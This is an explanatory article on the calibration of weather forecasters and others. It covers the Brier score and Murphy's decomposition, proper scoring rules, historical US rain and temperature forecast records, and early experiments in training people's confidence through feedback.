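# Calibration of weather forecasters and the effects of feedback training

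## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The idea applies to anyone who puts a number on a belief, such as a doctor judging the chance of pneumonia or a student saying how sure he is of an exam answer. Weather forecasters are the best-known example of well-calibrated professionals. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the research and found that forecasters with several years' practice at stating probabilities were well calibrated, while most other people were not, usually because they were too sure of themselves.

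The usual explanation for weather forecasters' good calibration is feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain today knows by tomorrow whether it rained, and this happens hundreds of times a year. If feedback is what makes forecasters calibrated, other people should be able to learn calibration the same way, and psychologists have been trying to teach them since the 1950s. The same question now arises for machines, including robots, that learn to estimate their chances of success from the outcomes of their own attempts. Whether such training has worked depends a good deal on what is measured, because a forecast can be good or bad in more than one way.

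### The calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, researchers collect a large number of probability statements and check each against the facts. They group the statements by stated probability (60% to 69%, for example), calculate the share of each group that was true, and plot that share against the group's average stated probability. For a perfectly calibrated person, the points fall on the diagonal. Someone who gives a 70% chance to a statement that turns out false has not necessarily made a mistake, but if only 25 out of 10,000 statements given a 70% chance were true, as Lichtenstein and colleagues put it, something would be wrong with the assessments.

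A person is overconfident if their "80%" statements come true 70% of the time, and underconfident if they come true 95% of the time. How overconfidence appears on the curve depends on the format of the question. In many quiz experiments, people pick one of two answers and then give the probability that they are right, so their numbers run from 50% to 100% and an overconfident curve lies below the diagonal. Rain forecasters use the whole scale from 0 to 100%, and overconfident forecasts are too extreme at both ends, with rain falling on fewer than 90% of the "90%" days and more than 10% of the "10%" days. The curve is then too flat, as Stone and Opel (2000) point out in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, finds this hard-easy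 effect in AI systems too.

Other names for calibration in older papers include "realism" and "external validity". Meteorologists usually call it "reliability", and they call the calibration curve a "reliability diagram".

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Stone and Opel borrow an example from the psychologists Varda Liberman and Amos Tversky, in which a doctor puts the chance of a boy at 50% for every unborn child. The doctor is calibrated, since about half of all babies are boys, but parents learn nothing from the forecasts. The doctor lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

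### The Brier score and its three parts

The most common measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives scores twice as large because its formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain".

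Suppose that it rains on 30 days out of 100, and that three forecasters have covered all of them.

- Forecaster A says 30% every day.
- Forecaster B says 60% on 40 of the days, of which 24 are wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 are wet.
- Forecaster C sorts the days exactly as B does, but says 80% where B says 60%.

A's score is 0.21, B's is 0.15 and C's is 0.166. B is the best of them, but the bare scores do not show why, or what A and C would have to do to catch up. Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, supplied the missing piece in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which splits the Brier score into three terms. For a yes/no event the formula is:

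Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, and ō is the base rate, the share of all occasions on which the event happened. The forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities, such as 10% and 60%. For each probability pₖ, nₖ is the number of times the forecaster used it, and oₖ is the share of those times on which the event happened. Σ means "add up over all the probabilities used".

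The first term, uncertainty, depends only on the weather and is largest when the event happens half the time. If it rains on 30% of days, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster. The second term is calibration error, which Murphy called "reliability". It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and how often the event happened on days given that forecast. The third term, resolution, measures discrimination by how far the event's frequency in each of those groups of days differs from its overall frequency. Resolution has a minus sign because it lowers the score.

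| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.166 |

B's resolution is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² for the likely-wet days plus 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² for the likely-dry days, or 0.036 + 0.024 = 0.06. This accounts for all of B's advantage over A. C has the same resolution because C separates the days in the same way. C does worse than B by 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.016, entirely because of the 40 days on which C said 80% and rain fell 60% of the time.

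Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts would not help a farmer choose which day to cut hay. Anyone with a table of past rainfall could issue them for the whole season in advance.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert shows that each term can also be read as the difference between two scores, as forecasters A, B and C illustrate. Replacing each of C's probabilities with the frequency that actually followed it gives B's forecasts, so C's calibration error is C's score minus B's. Resolution is the score of the constant base-rate forecast (A) minus B's, and uncertainty is A's score.

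C's fault is easy to correct. Anyone who has kept a record of C's forecasts and their outcomes can tell C to say 60% instead of 80%, a correction known as recalibration. Recalibration can't turn A into B, because A's forecasts are all the same and don't distinguish one day from another. Toth, Talagrand and Zhu (2006), in *The attributes of forecast systems*, make the same distinction for weather models. They say that statistical correction can always restore calibration if the record is long enough and conditions are stable, whereas better resolution requires more knowledge of how the weather develops. They add that users who take uncalibrated forecasts at face value can suffer real harm, however well the forecasts discriminate.

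A trainee can improve her calibration by moving all her answers towards the base rate, which makes her more like A. If a training study reported only calibration, this change would look like progress. Yates (1982) complained in *External Correspondence* that research typically emphasised calibration, "perhaps to the neglect of" more important aspects of accuracy.

Yates also warns against comparing raw Brier scores across different sets of cases. One diagnostician scores 0.13 on a caseload in which 10% of patients had the disease, and another scores 0.23 on a caseload in which 45% did. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.09 on the first caseload and about 0.25 on the second, which is harder to predict. The first diagnostician therefore did worse than a constant forecast, despite having the lower (better) score, and the second did slightly better than one.

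### Why it does not pay to shade a forecast

Forecasters who know the scoring formula may be tempted to state probabilities that improve their score instead of the ones they believe. Brier saw this as a central problem in judging forecasts and wanted a score that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". Statisticians now call such a score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters can do no better on average than to state the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement does worse on average. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard treatment.

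The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty only by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes the chance of rain is q and announces p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Her announcement doesn't affect the first term. The second term is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q in either direction. If she believes the chance of rain is 60%, her expected penalty is 0.24 for announcing 60%, 0.28 for 80% and 0.40 for 100%.

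If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the score would no longer reward honest forecasts. A forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 60% would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for saying so and only 0.40 for forecasting 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that under this rule, forecasters always do better on average by moving to 0 or 100%, whichever is nearer, unless their belief is exactly 50%. In the rain example, the unsquared penalty would even reverse the ranking, with 0.284 for the overconfident C and 0.30 for the calibrated B. Under the Brier score, rounding every forecast to 0 or 100% would raise B's score to 0.22, slightly worse than A's.

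Many papers instead report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast. With A as the reference, B's skill score is about 0.29 and C's is about 0.21. Skill scores are easier to read, but Jolliffe and Stephenson note that they are technically no longer proper when the reference uses a base rate from the same sample of events, unless that sample is very large.

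### Checking intervals

When a question has a numerical answer, such as tomorrow's high temperature or the cost of a bridge, a person can state a range and how confident they are that the true value lies inside it. If they are well calibrated, their 90% intervals will contain the true value about 90% of the time over many questions.

People's intervals seldom contain the true value as often as they should. According to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 20 to 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. Language models are even more overconfident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals around population statistics such as disease rates, and the intervals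 contained the true value between 9 and 44% of the time.

The share of hits measures only calibration, so it has the same weakness that makes A look good. Someone could reach exactly 90% by giving an absurdly wide range nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time. McKenzie and colleagues found a milder version of this when they compared information technology professionals with students. The professionals' intervals were centred closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowered it. These effects cancelled out, so the professionals' hit rate was no better than the students', even though the professionals' intervals were clearly more informative.

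### How many forecasts it takes

Chance affects every calibration curve, especially when there are few forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says "70%" only ten times, there is about a three in ten chance that the event will occur either five or fewer times or at least nine times, making her look badly calibrated. With 100 such forecasts, the observed share will usually be between 61 and 79%, and with 1,000, between 67 and 73%. These figures apply to a single point on the curve and assume that the events are independent. Rainy days tend to cluster, so a season of forecasts provides less evidence than the same number of forecasts of independent events.

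C's error is large enough to detect in 40 days. If the chance of rain on those days had really been 80%, there would be 24 or fewer wet days in less than one in a hundred such runs. If C had said 70%, a count that low would occur by chance in roughly one run in nine, which is too often to be confident that the forecasts were wrong.

Grouping the forecasts also adds some noise. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal groups, and got drastically different curves from the same data. They address this with an algorithm that merges neighbouring groups until the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) add bars to the plot that show how far a calibrated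 forecaster's points could stray by chance. Very fine groups also make a forecaster's discrimination look better than it is. If each forecast has its own group, every group is either all wet or all dry, and the resolution term is perfect.

Experimenters often make up for a shortage of data by pooling many people's answers to a few questions. This can hide individual differences, since one person's overconfidence may offset another's underconfidence. It also makes the result depend heavily on which questions are chosen. Lichtenstein and colleagues give "Are potatoes native to Ireland or Bolivia?" as an example of a question that most people answer confidently but wrongly, and a few such questions can make any group look overconfident.

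### Feedback, transfer and shift

Outcome feedback is information about what happened, or which answer was right. C gets it every evening by looking at the rain gauge.

Performance feedback is a summary of a person's own past accuracy, such as a calibration curve or a Brier score. An example is a table showing C that rain fell on 60% of the "80%" days. C could calculate this from the daily outcomes, but only by keeping records. The table doesn't help C decide which days are likely to be wet, so Stone and Opel expected performance feedback to improve calibration but not discrimination.

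Environmental feedback is teaching about the subject itself, or about which cues predict the event. For example, a doctor might be told that high fever goes with pneumonia, or a forecaster might be taught which cloud patterns come before rain. The term is a little misleading, since the lesson need not respond to anything the learner has done.

Transfer is improvement on a kind of question or task that the training did not include. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found considerable learning on the trained task, modest transfer to several related tasks and none to two others.

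Shift is a difference between the conditions in which someone learned or adjusted their confidence and the conditions in which they use it. Recalibration is vulnerable to shift because, as Toth and colleagues point out, the method assumes that forecasts and weather will keep behaving as they did in the past. If C learned over one summer to say 60% on days when C used to say 80%, the habit would make C's forecasts worse in a winter when 80% of such days were wet.

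## Probabilities in weather forecasts and how well they held, 1906 to 1984

### From weights to percentages

According to Murphy's *The early history of probability forecasts* (1998), some weather forecasts carried odds or probabilities more than 200 years ago. The earliest for which Lichtenstein and colleagues give results date from 1906. W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, wanted every forecast to include a number for the "weight or degree of probability" the forecaster attached to it, and he reported the outcomes of 1,951 predictions.

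Predictions that Cooke marked 5 ("almost certain to be verified") came true 98.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for those he marked 4 ("normal probability") and 78.7% for those he marked 3 ("doubtful"). Cooke could evidently tell his safer predictions from his riskier ones, an ability called discrimination. His calibration cannot be judged, because his weights were not numerical probabilities that could be compared with these percentages. A reader who took "doubtful" to mean even odds would have greatly underestimated how often those predictions came true.

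Percentages remove that ambiguity. In 1920, C. Hallenbeck published an account of how the US Weather Bureau office at Roswell, New Mexico, was issuing rain forecasts for the Pecos Valley as numerical probabilities. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, suggests that this may be the first account of probability forecasts in the modern sense, which give a number for a clearly defined event.

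Glenn Brier argued in a Weather Bureau paper of 1944, six years before he published his score, that probability statements would make forecasts more valuable to users and easier to check. Users can check forecasts of 30% by counting how often it rained after them, but they cannot tell whether a forecast of "a chance of rain" was right. Words also mean different things to different forecasters. Stallard complained in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* that some would say "chance" when they believed rain had a 50% probability and others when they thought it less than 20%.

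In the winter of 1949–50, eight Weather Bureau forecasters in Salt Lake City gave each 12-hour rain forecast a probability of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Their 1,095 probabilities were too high over most of the scale. Meteorologists call this overforecasting, as distinct from overconfidence, in which high probabilities are too high and low ones too low. Lichtenstein and colleagues think the forecasters may have been hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one.

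Hedging can't fully explain forecasters' errors. In a 1962 paper, Halbert Root examined 4,138 rain forecasts and found overconfidence. When the forecasters gave low probabilities, it rained more often than they said it would, which is the mistake a hedging forecaster would take most care to avoid.

The best calibration in these early trials came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Frederick Sanders collected 12,635 forecasts in the 1950s. The forecasters used eleven probabilities, from 0 to 100%, for events that included rain, gusts, cloud amount, visibility and thunderstorms. By then a private company, the Travelers Weather Service, had also begun to issue experimental rain probabilities.

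### Two years in Philadelphia

The most detailed early tally comes from the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office. From February 1963 to January 1965, the forecaster on duty stated a probability of rain four times a day for each 12-hour period in the forecast. The forecasters chose the probabilities using their own judgment, usually in steps of 10%. Rain counted if the gauge at the international airport collected a measurable amount.

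The table below compares the same office's forecasts at three ranges, using Stallard's counts. Each cell gives the share of periods in which it rained, followed by the number of forecasts. Some counts are rounded because Stallard divided the few 15% and 25% forecasts equally between the neighbouring groups.

| Stated probability | 12–24 hours ahead | 24–36 hours ahead | 36–48 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
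| Under 10% | 3% of 781 | 5% of 680 | 7% of 285 |
| 10% | 10% of 198 | 11% of 304 | 16% of 191 |
| 20% | 19% of 157 | 25% of 197 | 21% of 124 |
| 30% | 33% of 68 | 34% of 70 | 34% of 46 |
| 40% | 37% of 49 | 44% of 55 | 33% of 30 |
| 50% | 52% of 23 | 54% of 24 | 31% of 16 |
| 60% | 61% of 61 | 50% of 70 | 52% of 27 |
| 70% | 69% of 32 | 69% of 29 | 70% of 10 |
| 80% | 80% of 35 | 84% of 19 | too few |
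| 90% | 83% of 41 | 80% of 15 | too few |
| Over 90% | 89% of 18 | none | none |

For forecasts made 12 to 24 hours ahead, the frequency of rain was within about three percentage points of the stated probability at every level from 10% to 80%. This close match was partly luck, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says "50%" only 23 times will often miss by ten points. Calibration was worse at the top of the scale, where rain followed 83% of the "90%" forecasts at 12 to 24 hours and 80% at 24 to 36 hours, although the second figure rests on only 15 cases.

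The third column looks much worse. Rain was about as common after a forecast of 50% as after one of 30%. Stallard concluded that beyond 36 hours the average forecaster could not make distinctions as fine as 10% in the upper part of the scale, and recommended steps of 20% for public forecasts that far ahead.

The forecasts got worse at longer lead times mainly because the forecasters were less able to separate wet periods from dry ones. Resolution, which measures this ability, fell from 0.058 at 12 to 24 hours to 0.018 at 36 to 48 hours, a loss of more than two-thirds. Applying Murphy's formula to these counts gives a calibration error of about 0.0003 at the shorter lead time and about 0.003 at the longer one, both very small beside Brier scores of roughly 0.1.

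The forecasters stayed fairly well calibrated because they recognised this and became more cautious. They gave a probability of 80% or more in 94 of 1,462 forecasts at 12 to 24 hours, and in 3 of 731 at 36 to 48 hours.

### What a "30% chance of rain" refers to

In 1965 the Weather Bureau (now the National Weather Service) began to include rain probabilities in its public forecasts nationwide. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports that forecasters and the public resisted the probabilities at first, but within a decade seemed to regard them as an important part of the forecast.

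A 30% chance of rain means a 30% probability that at least 0.01 inch (about 0.25 mm) of precipitation will fall at a given point in the forecast area during the stated period. Snow counts as melted water, and in practice the point is the official rain gauge. The probability does not indicate how heavy the rain will be or how long it will last, so a drizzle that reaches 0.01 inch counts the same as a downpour.

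The official definition uses an average point probability because the chance of rain may differ from one part of a city to another. This average is also the expected share of the area that gets wet. If there are k gauges and pᵢ is the probability of rain at gauge i, the expected number of wet gauges is the sum of the pᵢ. Dividing that sum by k gives the expected share of wet gauges, which is also the average probability. A forecast of 30% could therefore mean a 30% chance that the whole city gets wet, or certainty that showers will wet 30% of it. A resident who does not know where the showers will fall faces the same risk in both cases.

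The chance of rain somewhere in the area is a different quantity and can be much higher. The meteorologist Edward Epstein worked out the relationship in 1966 for an idealised case with circular showers scattered at random around a circular forecast area. Let the forecast area have size 1, let each shower have size Q, and let there be N showers per unit of area on average. The chance that a given point stays dry is e^(−NQ). A shower touches the forecast area whenever its centre lies within the two radii added together, so the chance that the whole area stays dry is e^(−N(1 + √Q)²). Combining the two gives

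1 − P(area) = (1 − P(point))^((1 + 1/√Q)²)

If each shower is as large as the forecast area, the exponent is 4, and a 30% chance of rain at any one point means a 76% chance of rain somewhere in the area. If the rain area is a hundred times the size of the forecast area, as in a broad winter storm, the same 30% means only a 35% chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area.

Forecasters did not always distinguish between these quantities. Murphy and Winkler surveyed almost 700 of them and found that many used definitions other than the official one. In an experiment in St. Louis in the winter of 1972–73, 14 forecasters estimated the probability of rain at each of five gauges and anywhere in the metropolitan area. In 89% of cases, they gave the area the same probability as the gauge with the highest probability. Epstein's formula suggests that this was a reasonable approximation for large winter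 storms. In another 8% of cases, they gave the area a lower probability than one of the gauges inside it, which cannot be correct.

How well calibrated forecasters appear also depends on what counts as rain and where it is measured. For five months the Philadelphia office checked its forecasts in two ways. Its forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead gave an average 17% chance of rain. The airport gauge recorded rain in 14% of the periods, so by that measure the forecasts were too high on average. The office also used ten stations between Baltimore and Newark, and counted rain at a station if it exceeded a slightly higher amount or lasted more than an hour. By that standard the frequency of rain was 22%, and the same forecasts were too low.

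Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a similar problem with a year of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, where it was unclear whether the forecasters had meant to count traces of rain too small to measure. The 3,174 forecasts for six-hour periods were very well calibrated if traces counted, but too high if they did not. The 2,936 forecasts for twelve-hour periods were too low if traces counted and very well calibrated otherwise. A few points of overforecasting in an old data set may therefore mean only that the forecaster and the person checking the forecasts defined the event differently.

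### The national record

At the start of the national programme, even meteorologists did not know how far to trust the new probabilities. Epstein trusted each stated probability about as much as if he had seen ten such forecasts and the event had occurred at the stated rate. By his reckoning, the true frequency behind a 50% forecast could easily be anywhere between 20 and 80%.

The same method shows how quickly a forecaster's record can remove such doubts. Suppose a forecaster has stated the probability ρ on n occasions and it rained on r of them. If we start from Epstein's position, the best estimate of the true frequency is (10ρ + r)/(10 + n). The Philadelphia office made 157 forecasts of 20% in two years at the shortest range in the table. For these, the estimate is 19.5%, with plausible values from roughly 13 to 26%.

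The Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from its national programme at sites all over the country between April 1967 and March 1968, and Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted a quarter of them. Each of their three curves, one for each forecast period, is based on more than 16,800 forecasts. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 3 percentage points in the first period and 5 in the third. The third curve looks worse than that average because its largest errors are at high probabilities, which the forecasters seldom used so far ahead.

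Murphy told Lichtenstein and colleagues that these figures reflected forecasters' ability better than the earlier trials did. He attributed the improvement to the experience forecasters had gained with probabilities and to the use of data from their real work. Some of the earlier data came from experiments or from events that forecasters did not usually assign probabilities to.

Both explanations are plausible, but the record does not establish either. The early and late figures come from different offices and different people, so they are not evidence that any one forecaster improved. One exception is that forecasters at Great Falls and Seattle again overforecast in the winter of 1972–73, in 7,188 rain probabilities made as part of an experiment on computer guidance. The national programme was seven years old by then, and the forecasters made these judgments on their ordinary shifts.

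The errors were small enough that most researchers considered the matter settled. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from routine forecasts and experiments that forecasters could state such probabilities "in a reliable manner", which in meteorology means with good calibration. Wilks cites about 12,000 rain forecasts from half of 1980 and argues that, with records of this size and quality, users can take the stated probabilities at face value. The review *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) describes the field as unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers had evaluated in detail.

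This evidence is mostly about rain within the next two days. At Philadelphia it rained in about 18% of the 12-hour periods, so a forecaster there saw many wet and dry outcomes in a year. It would take decades to collect as many cases of a tornado striking a particular town. Good calibration for tomorrow's rain doesn't guarantee the same for events that are rare or further ahead, so forecasters' calibration on those has to be tested separately.

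### Temperature intervals in Denver

A temperature forecast such as "between 63 and 67 degrees" does not show how sure the forecaster is. Statisticians call a range with a probability attached a credible interval.

Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, tested such intervals with four forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Denver. The four veterans averaged 26 years in weather forecasting and almost six years of experience with probabilities. Between August 1972 and March 1973, they made 254 forecasts of the city's high and low temperatures, working on them whenever they were on public forecasting duty. Before they started, they met the experimenters, received long written instructions and could make practice forecasts.

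Two of the forecasters used variable-width intervals, in which the probability is fixed and the forecaster chooses the range. They found the ends of each interval by repeatedly dividing a range of temperatures into two parts they judged equally likely. Suppose a forecaster sets her median for tomorrow's high at 70°F, meaning she thinks the high is equally likely to be above or below it. She splits the temperatures below 70°F into two equally likely parts, say at 67°F, and then splits the part below 67°F the same way, perhaps at 64°F. If she does the same above the median and arrives at 73°F and 75°F, her 50% interval is 67 to 73°F and her 75% interval is 64 to 75°F. Finally, she checks whether the high seems as likely to fall inside the first interval as outside it, and three times as likely to fall inside the second as outside it.

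The other two forecasters used fixed-width intervals. They also began with a median, but then stated the probabilities that the temperature would fall within 5°F and 9°F ranges centred on it.

| Interval | Forecasts | Stated probability | Temperatures inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable width, 50% | 132 | 50% | 45% |
| Variable width, 75% | 132 | 75% | 73% |
| Fixed width, 5°F | 122 | 60% on average | 46% |
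| Fixed width, 9°F | 122 | 80% on average | 66% |

The variable-width intervals were well calibrated. The temperature fell inside 60 of the 132 intervals meant to contain it 50% of the time, against an expected 66. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get 60 or fewer about one time in six. The temperature fell inside 97 of the 75% intervals, against an expected 99. When it fell outside, it was nearly as likely to be below the interval as above it.

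The forecasters achieved this with ranges narrow enough to be useful. Their 50% intervals averaged 6.2°F and their 75% intervals 11.7°F. Intervals calculated from Denver's temperatures in the same month over the previous five years were about twice as wide, at 14.8°F and 24.2°F, and less well calibrated.

The fixed-width forecasters were clearly overconfident. Their average probabilities for the 5°F and 9°F ranges were both 14 percentage points too high. They gave a 5°F range a probability of 60% on 31 occasions, and the temperature fell inside it only 35% of the time. For the 9°F range, they used 80% most often and were right 62% of the time when they did. They were certain about a 9°F range 13 times and were wrong once.

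Their medians missed the actual temperature by an average of 3.6°F, compared with 3.8°F for all four forecasters together, so they were no worse at forecasting temperature. But they were too confident in those medians. They gave an average probability of 60% to a range of 5°F, while their colleagues gave 50% to ranges that were usually wider.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the forecasters' own habits, because each forecaster used only one method and each group had only two forecasters. The method may have helped, since splitting a range into two equally likely parts may well be easier than estimating the probability that a temperature falls inside it, and Murphy and Winkler note that forecasters find even-odds judgments easier than others. An earlier experiment by Murphy, Cameron Peterson and Kurt Snapper had also found that forecasters could use credible intervals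 to express their uncertainty, but it tested only the variable-width kind.

The forecasters did well overall with variable-width intervals, but their individual results differed. The temperature fell inside 53% of one forecaster's 50% intervals but only 37.5% of the other's. The second forecaster's intervals were almost a degree narrower on average, which suggests mild overconfidence. However, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score that low by chance about three times in a hundred.

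Calibration also depended on how far ahead the forecast was. The 50% intervals contained the temperature 52% of the time for forecasts about 12 hours ahead, but only 39% of the time for forecasts about 24 hours ahead. The forecasters should have widened their intervals to allow for the extra uncertainty, but on average they widened them by only a quarter of a degree.

The rain tallies can hide such differences more easily because they combine the forecasts of a whole office or country. If it rained on 60% of the days when half the country's forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, and on 80% of the days when the other half did, the national curve would pass exactly through 70% even though no forecaster was calibrated at that level.

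## The first experiments in training people's confidence, 1958 to 1980

Researchers need an experiment, rather than a national rain record, to tell whether feedback made any one forecaster calibrated. They have to train individuals, test them before and after, and compare them with untrained people. The psychologists Joe Adams and Pauline Austin Adams ran an early experiment of this kind in 1958, using pairs of words instead of weather.

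### Word pairs, coloured dots and weights

In each session, participants read 156 pairs of words and decided whether the two words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, knowing that about 70% of the answers they rated 70 should be right. After each of five sessions, 14 of them received a tally of their results and a calibration curve. A control group of six saw only how often they had used each number, not how often they had been right.

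The Adamses measured the average distance between stated confidence and the percentage of correct answers. Someone who was right 60% of the time when 80% sure would score 20. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the trained group's scores fell by an average of 48% between the first and fifth days, while the control group's rose by 36%. Thirteen of the 14 trained people improved. If feedback had no effect and each person was as likely to get worse as better, at least 13 would improve in only about one in a thousand experiments. The control group was small, but its results suggest that practice without feedback is not enough to improve calibration.

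These people were trained and tested on the same kind of question. Adams and Adams (1961), in *Realism of confidence judgments*, also tested whether training transferred to a new task, and this time varied the training. Participants estimated the percentage of blue dots in arrays of red and blue ones on the first day, judged general statements true or false on the second and fourth, and lifted weights blindfolded on the third. On the fifth day they were tested on word pairs, which were new to them. Eight people who had received calibration feedback on the first four days were significantly better calibrated on the word pairs than eight who had received none. The gain was smaller than on the trained tasks, according to Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*.

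A 1962 study by the psychologist Oskamp, which Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe, compared two ways to improve calibration. Using personality-test profiles, 28 undergraduates judged whether each of 200 men in a veterans' hospital was a psychiatric or a medical patient. They were right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%. Oskamp then split them into two matched groups and had them judge the same profiles again.

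One group received performance feedback after every 50 profiles, including a calibration curve and advice on improving it. These students lowered their average confidence from 78% to 74%, but their accuracy stayed at 68%. The other group learned four simple rules for reading the profiles and, for part of the session, heard which of their answers were right. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, while their confidence stayed at 78%.

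Both groups became better calibrated, and the second improved slightly more. Its members had learned enough about the profiles to justify more of their existing confidence, without becoming any more cautious. A calibration score alone does not distinguish this from the first group's improvement, although a hospital would have good reason to prefer the second group's.

### Army image interpreters

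Lichtenstein and colleagues knew of no further work in the ten years after Oskamp's, but the US Army had begun studying the problem. Its image interpreters searched aerial photographs for guns, vehicles and fortifications, and labelled what they found "positive", "probable" or "possible". Because these words meant different things to different people, Army researchers began using a scale from 0 to 100 instead. With it, they found that some interpreters were right less than half the time when highly confident.

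Thomas and Sadacca (1967), in *Impact of Feedback on Accuracy of Confidence Levels Assigned by Interpreters*, tried to correct this with 60 trainees who were about to graduate from the Army's intelligence school. The trainees worked through one set of photographs on each of three successive days. After the first day, the researchers formed four groups of 15 with similar calibration. Three groups received feedback at the start of the second and third days:

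- The first group had three minutes to study a summary sheet, which compared each trainee's confidence with the percentage of correct identifications.
- The second group received the same sheet along with their marked answers and the photographs, and had 20 minutes to study them.
- The third group received the summary sheet and a table of results that supposedly came from earlier classes. The table showed good calibration with slight overconfidence, and Thomas and Sadacca expected trainees who fell short of it to feel uncomfortable and adjust.

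The table below gives the average distance between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. Thomas and Sadacca took this measure from the Adamses.

| Feedback | Day 1 (before feedback) | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sheet | 39.1 | 32.0 | 38.9 |
| Summary sheet, marked answers and photographs | 39.7 | 39.9 | 43.7 |
| Summary sheet and other classes' results | 39.3 | 29.8 | 35.3 |
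| None | 39.5 | 43.2 | 49.4 |

Because the third set of photographs was harder (only 32% of identifications were correct, compared with 40% on the second day), it is fairer to compare the summary-sheet group with the group that had no feedback. The summary-sheet group was 11 points better than that group on the second day and 10 points better on the third, even though its own gains seemed to disappear by the third day. For the group that also saw other classes' results, the advantage was 13 points and then 14. Nearly all the benefit therefore appeared after the first feedback, and the second added little.

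The trainees who reviewed their marked answers gained least, even though they had the most information and time. Thomas and Sadacca suggest that the photographs distracted these trainees from the summary sheet. None of the three kinds of feedback significantly affected how many targets the trainees found or how accurately they identified them.

Thomas and Sadacca concluded that the ratings were still too inaccurate to use and that two feedback sessions were not enough. Some of the remaining error may have been noise. A sample summary sheet covers only 29 identifications, with nine in the top confidence band and seven in the next. A perfectly calibrated interpreter who says "50%" only three times will appear to be off by 25 points on average. Trainees who received such sheets may therefore have adjusted their ratings in response to chance results.

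### Two hundred questions a session

Lichtenstein and colleagues, considering how to design a training experiment, also saw that with too few questions an experimenter might tell a trainee that she is underconfident when she is really overconfident. They simulated a person who says 20% when she ought to say 35%, and 80% when she ought to say 70%. On a 100-question test, she could have as much as a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. They expected each session to need 100 to 200 questions.

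Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained 24 people in two experiments, published as *Training for calibration*. The trainees answered 200 general-knowledge questions a session, for 11 sessions in the first experiment and three in the second. Each question had two possible answers, so the trainees' probabilities ran from 50% to 100%.

After each session, the trainees saw their calibration curve and their scores, including the Brier score and measures of calibration and overconfidence. According to Stone and Opel, an experimenter then discussed these with them for five to ten minutes. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) mention in a follow-up report, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, that the trainees did not learn the correct answer to any question. They therefore received performance feedback without outcome feedback, so a trainee could find out that she was right on 65% of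 her "80%" answers, but not which of those answers were right.

The training worked, and almost all the improvement came after the first feedback. Trainees in the second experiment, who had three sessions, learned in the same way as those in the first, who had 11. About a third of all trainees had used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before the training.

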